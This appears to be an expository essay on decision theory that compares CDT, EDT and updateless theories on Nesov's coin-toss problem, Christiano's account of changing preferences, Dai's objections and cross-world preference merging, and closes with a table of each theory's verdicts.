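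Logical causation also has a practical problem. We can learn about physical causes by experiment, but nobody can yet say how an agent could find out what would happen if its code produced a different output. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, so MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

None of these theories determines whose money counts. The usual case for paying, as given in the forum post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, is that your decision affects both the heads and tails universes, the two have equal weight, and by agreeing to pay "you win more cookies overall". That is a good argument for someone who wants the cookies in both universes, but the selfish listener doesn't want those in the heads universe.

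Some people conclude that the dispute between FDT and CDT is about preferences. One forum commenter suggested that FDT agents value all their copies equally, while CDT agents care only about the copy they find themselves to be. Another objected that a decision theory doesn't value anything. An FDT agent still cooperates with its twin even if it cares only about its own prison sentence. The first commenter replied that he had meant cases in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, such as the transparent boxes. Both seem right about different parts of the theory. Preferences about other copies can substitute for updatelessness, but an FDT agent doesn't need them to cooperate with its twin.

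### Christiano's changing preferences

Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI with human interests, argues for the preference reading, on which the apparent differences between EDT and UDT are better explained as differences in what agents want. He begins with a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day but gets new goals every midnight. On Monday it wants to make art, and it would prevent the coming change if it could. On Tuesday it wants to spread joy, so it has no special reason to go on making art, and it isn't irrational to stop.

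Christiano thinks he changes in a similar way. At 7 a.m. he believes there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. If one of his two possible future selves has to stub a toe, he doesn't mind which. After hearing the bell, he would strongly prefer that the self in the silent world stub his toe. You could reply that he cared about himself all along and has only learned which world is real.

To answer this, Christiano supposes that somebody duplicates him at 7 and takes the copies to two cities, and that the bell will ring in only one of them. Before the duplication, he cares about both copies, but a copy that hears the bell then cares far more about itself. Both copies are real, so discovering which world is real can't explain the change. Someone could reply that he only ever cared about "the real me", but he thinks the meaning of that phrase would then have changed instead of his preferences,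 which amounts to the same thing.

He then turns to the transparent boxes. In his version, the small box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $10,000 in the big box only if it foresees that you would leave the small box whatever you saw in the big one. You look and find the big box empty, so you can either take the small box and get $1,000 or leave it and get nothing. Before you looked, you would have wanted to commit to leaving it, because people who always leave the small box get $10,000. An EDT agent could also have closed its eyes, and would then have left the small box, since doing so would have been good evidence that the big one was full.

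Christiano's explanation is that your preferences changed when you saw the empty box. Until then, you cared about all your possible versions in proportion to their probability. Now you care only about the version in front of the empty box, which has no more reason to give up $1,000 than the creature has to make art on Tuesday. The selfish listener has changed in the same way. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni instead treats earlier and later selves as differing mainly in their evidence.

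It also suggests a reply to people who fault a decision theory when agents who follow it abandon their plans. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan rationally choosable if you could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that you would follow it. A plan is rationally implementable if you could rationally carry it out when the time comes. Dynamic consistency is the principle that a plan is rationally choosable exactly when it is rationally implementable. For the selfish Mira, paying Omega is choosable but, without a penalty, not implementable. If her preferences changed in between, her decision theory is no more at fault than the creature's is when it changes its plan at midnight.

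The argument is more convincing for copies than for coin tosses. A copy that stops caring about the other copy stops caring about somebody who exists, whereas someone who hears "tails" and stops caring about the winner may think there is no winner to care about. Her preferences need not have changed, since both before and after the toss she can want money for whoever she actually turns out to be. People who think that only actual people matter will see a real difference between the two cases, though Christiano would call it a difference in wording. They can accept his account of the copies and keep the ordinary account of the coin.

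Christiano allows for this disagreement. He asks whether, once he has heard the bell, he should still care about the happiness of people in the world where it didn't ring, and he thinks a mind could work either way. People's intuitions can also depend on whether the bell rang by chance or was bound to ring and they didn't know it.

A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* gave an example of the second kind, in which Omega settles the bet by the quadrillionth digit of pi. The digit is the same in every branch of reality, so you can't suppose that a real person in another branch gets the money. But anyone who hasn't worked out the digit would profit on average by committing to pay. On the rule reading, this case needs only the probabilities the agent gave the digit before learning it. On the preference reading, the payer has to care about someone in a world that couldn't have existed,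 which is much harder to recognise as something people want.

Money that someone plans to give away raises fewer of these difficulties. Christiano would give up $1 so that his copy in another city could have $2, because either copy could use the money to do good. He thinks his altruistic preferences are roughly stable and his indexical ones are not. He is tentatively comfortable with UDT and no longer finds updating plausible as a basic principle of rational choice. But he doesn't think the instability of selfish preferences is much of an argument for leaving the small box.

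### How much could correlated choices achieve?

In the comments on Christiano's post, readers discussed what an agent would gain by keeping its preferences fixed. Christiano thought the case for doing so was unusually clear in the transparent boxes problem. He wrote that your present values are a reasonable compromise among your possible future versions, so keeping them lets those versions make trades that benefit them all.

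One commenter doubted that these trades account for much of the benefit. Versions of you that could make such trades are probably similar enough to make them through correlated choices alone, provided they use EDT. Suppose each of two copies can give up $1 so that the other receives $2. A copy that takes its own choice as evidence of the other's expects to gain $1 by giving and nothing by keeping its dollar, so both give even though neither cares about the other.

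If only the first copy can give, giving costs it $1 and brings it nothing, however closely the two copies resemble each other, so a selfish copy keeps its money. If it still cared about both copies equally, it would give. The commenter described such gifts as one-way transfers from versions that are well placed to help to versions that are well placed to receive help. Because these transfers predictably benefit some versions and harm others, they count as a gain only if there is some way to compare welfare between versions. In the commenter's view, mutually beneficial trades are a small part of what fixed preferences achieve, and the rest comes from these transfers and from changes in which future versions exist.

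In Nesov's problem, whoever hears "tails" can only give and whoever hears "heads" can only receive, so correlation between them yields none of the $4,950. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma adds a payment in the other direction, so an EDT agent can pay there without caring about anyone else.

Even a two-way trade can fail once an agent has learned what its partner did. Christiano suggested that Tuesday's creature might be kind to its Wednesday self because its choice is correlated with the one Monday's creature made. It might also repay Monday's creature for its preparations, if Monday's creature was good at predicting what it would do. A commenter objected that an ordinary EDT agent gains nothing by doing either once it has seen how helpful its predecessor was. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for UDT agents, or for agents who think they may exist in someone's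 imagination.

Another correction concerned the transparent boxes. A policy of leaving the small box when the big one is empty doesn't make anyone who sees a full box richer, because they already have their $10,000. It only makes it more likely that someone will see a full box. So to want to leave the $1,000, you have to care which of your possible versions come to exist, as well as how each one fares. Nesov's problem doesn't require this, because someone hears "heads" with probability one half whatever your policy is, and the policy determines only how much money that person gets.

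### Dai's challenge to updateless theories

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has come to doubt that it is on the right track, partly because of the limits on what preferences it can represent. A UDT agent ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark anyone in it as "me". The agent can favour one person over another, or one copy over another, but its favourite must stay the same whatever it observes. People seem to have indexical preferences, and Dai thinks UDT avoids the problem by assuming that its agents don't have them.

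Someone in a forum discussion with Dai proposed a translation. Let u(h, i) be the value of history h to a selfish agent who occupies position i in it. Before learning its position, such an agent would in many simple cases want to commit to UDT with the utility function

u′(h) = u(h, 1) + u(h, 2) + … (one term for each position)

If Mira adopts this before the toss, u′ includes the winner's $10,000, and paying is worth $4,950. The same person suggested that someone who had failed to commit could still adopt UDT later, counting only the people who had already made her observation. If the selfish listener does this after hearing "tails", paying is worth −$50. The same updateless rule therefore leads to paying in the first case and refusing in the second.

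Dai saw nothing mathematically wrong with the late version, but he thought that adopting it would replace an agent's indexical selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind of selfishness. She might reasonably want to think about it for a long time first, and she probably couldn't make the change binding.

They were discussing a problem known as Bomb, in which you must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand one costs money. The left-hand one is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one. You can see the bomb. A selfish person would have wanted to commit in advance to taking the left-hand box, because the predictor would then almost certainly have put no bomb in it. Dai imagined her answering that she made no such commitment, so, given her values, it is rational to avoid the bomb. He wasn't sure how to reply unless somebody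 could show that indexically selfish values are wrong.

Preferences about one's own future experiences are especially hard to translate into a ranking of world histories. Another forum discussion is about whether someone who expects to be tortured in an hour should first make many copies of himself who won't be. With 99 such copies, he might feel that his chance of experiencing torture had fallen to 1%. But if he ranks world histories, the copies don't help, because one person is still tortured. He has to decide which of these views expresses what he wants before he can use UDT.

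Success against other agents doesn't vindicate updatelessness either, since CDT agents can do better in a mixed population. Dai describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few CDT agents, who meet at random in prisoner's dilemmas without knowing whom they face. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. If 10% of the population uses CDT and the updateless agents all cooperate, an updateless agent earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average, and a CDT agent earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The CDT agents therefore have no selfish reason to become updateless. One commenter didn't think this was a serious problem for updateless theories, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choices match theirs.

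### Should people stop their concern from narrowing?

Dai asked Christiano whether a person about to be copied should, if the technology existed, alter his brain so that both copies would go on caring about each other. Christiano thought that one would want to resolve to go on caring. He wasn't sure that preventing a change of preferences is generally worth much sacrifice, because an agent's choices relate in complicated ways to those of its future and past copies. But he thought it fairly clear that if your preferences are about to change at random into one of two sets, you should give something up to have them become a suitably weighted mixture of both. Here the mixture is the concern you already have, so he saw an unusually strong argument for preventing the change.

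In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai distinguishes freezing one's values from rewinding them. An agent whose concern narrows with each observation would want to freeze its present values, because freezing them best serves those values. A human might instead decide the earlier narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it. As a commenter elsewhere noted, an agent that freezes its values stops losing parts of them but doesn't recover what it has already lost.

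The choice affects whom Mira would pay for. If she freezes her values before Omega tosses the coin, she will still care about every Mira who might result, and will pay in Nesov's problem without a contract. She won't pay for Tom's benefit, because she had stopped caring about him long before then. If she rewinds her values to a time before she knew she was Mira, she will also care about Tom and pay for him. Dai observes that someone who rewinds to before her first observation is no longer selfish at all. So if selfishness is reasonable, a person would need some reason to stop rewinding at one point and not another.

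Dai mentions a third possibility, that someone who values not having too alien a way of deciding might keep a decision theory even though it looks irrational. He doesn't say which of the three is right.

One researcher, replying to Dai's list of open problems, thought that refusing to care about one's copies is a failure of rationality, and compared it to hyperbolic discounting, in which people weight the near future so heavily that they abandon their plans as the time to act approaches. In both cases, different versions of one person disagree about what matters, and a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement by internal negotiation. This argument gives a person who hasn't yet been copied a good reason to act, but it has less force for a copy that already exists, knows which copy it is and would lose from the settlement.

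There is also a moral objection to fixing your values. If the later self is a different agent, as Christiano's comparison with the creature suggests, then making sure she shares your values looks rather like brainwashing someone. Christiano accepted that a creature with changing preferences should respect its successors' values much as it respects other people's. He thought the transparent boxes were an easier case because the present values already take all the successors into account.

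### Merging preferences across possible worlds

If updateless agents can benefit one another across a coin toss, they might also be able to trade. In an example of Nesov's, a fair coin decides which of two agents, A or B, comes into existence. Say each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 100 units of what the other wants. Each then expects 50 units if both would produce what the other wants, compared with half a unit if both would serve themselves.

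Dai asked how far this reasoning goes. Two agents who know each other's source code should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and one way to do so is for both to adopt the same set of preferences, a compromise between their own. The same argument applies to agents in different possible worlds if each has identified the other. Repeating the step seems to imply that all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should adopt the same set of preferences. Dai added that the result might not take the form of maximising expected utility.

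Nesov replied that nobody has to change what they want. One can describe the same agents as cooperating individuals or as one merged agent. He proposed that the arrangement must improve on whatever any smaller group could achieve by cooperating on its own, and that agents more likely to have existed should count for more. He imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and has destroyed humanity. It might later restore some of what it destroyed, in exchange for what a benevolent AI would have done for it had people built one instead. A critic doubted that human values would get any noticeable share among so many possible preferences. Nesov answered that agents matter in the trade only if they would have given something in return.

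Dai thought that the agents would also need a rule for finding the compromise, and wondered whether the rule had to be so obviously fair that everyone would accept it without discussion. He looked to cooperative game theory, which studies the agreements that groups of players can reach. One of its central concepts is the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by acting for itself. As Dai understood the theory, the players first agree and then can't deviate. Strangers in different possible worlds have no opportunity to make an agreement and nobody to enforce it.

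A sceptic objected that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world where B doesn't exist. Nesov answered that people do care about worlds where they don't exist, since nobody would accept a penny a day for life in return for everyone else's eternal torture after his death. This is a good answer if A and B want things like paperclips, which can exist without them. It doesn't help agents who want money only for themselves, since B can't spend money in a world without him. Agents who don't care about each other can therefore trade in this way only if what they want doesn't depend on who or where they are.

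The proposal also can't show that anyone should be updateless, because it already relies on updatelessness. If A has updated on its own existence, B would keep its half of the bargain in a world that A has ruled out, so A gains nothing by keeping its own half.

### Verdicts by theory

The table below gives each theory's advice to someone whom Omega has asked for $100. She faces no penalty for refusing and, unless the table says otherwise, is sure that she is real. The first two cases are versions of Nesov's problem. In the third, the coin toss determined which of two duplicates Omega asks, and both duplicates know the result.

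EDT advises paying in the first case and refusing in the second, and the cases differ only in whether the listener still values money in the branch she has ruled out. Discussions of Nesov's problem usually assume that an EDT agent doesn't value that money, which is why they describe EDT as advising refusal. Updateless theories give no single answer in the second case until we specify whether the listener's preferences or those of her earlier self count.

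| Theory | The listener still cares about the winner | The listener has stopped caring about the winner | Duplicates who each want money only for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse, or pay if she may be Omega's simulation | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | Pay | Depends on the preferences: pay by those she had before the toss, refuse by those she has now | Refuse |
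| Updateless EDT and FDT | Pay | Depends on the preferences: pay by those she had before the toss, refuse by those she has now | Depends on the preferences: pay if she values her own money however the coin lands, refuse if she values it only in the outcome where Omega asks her |
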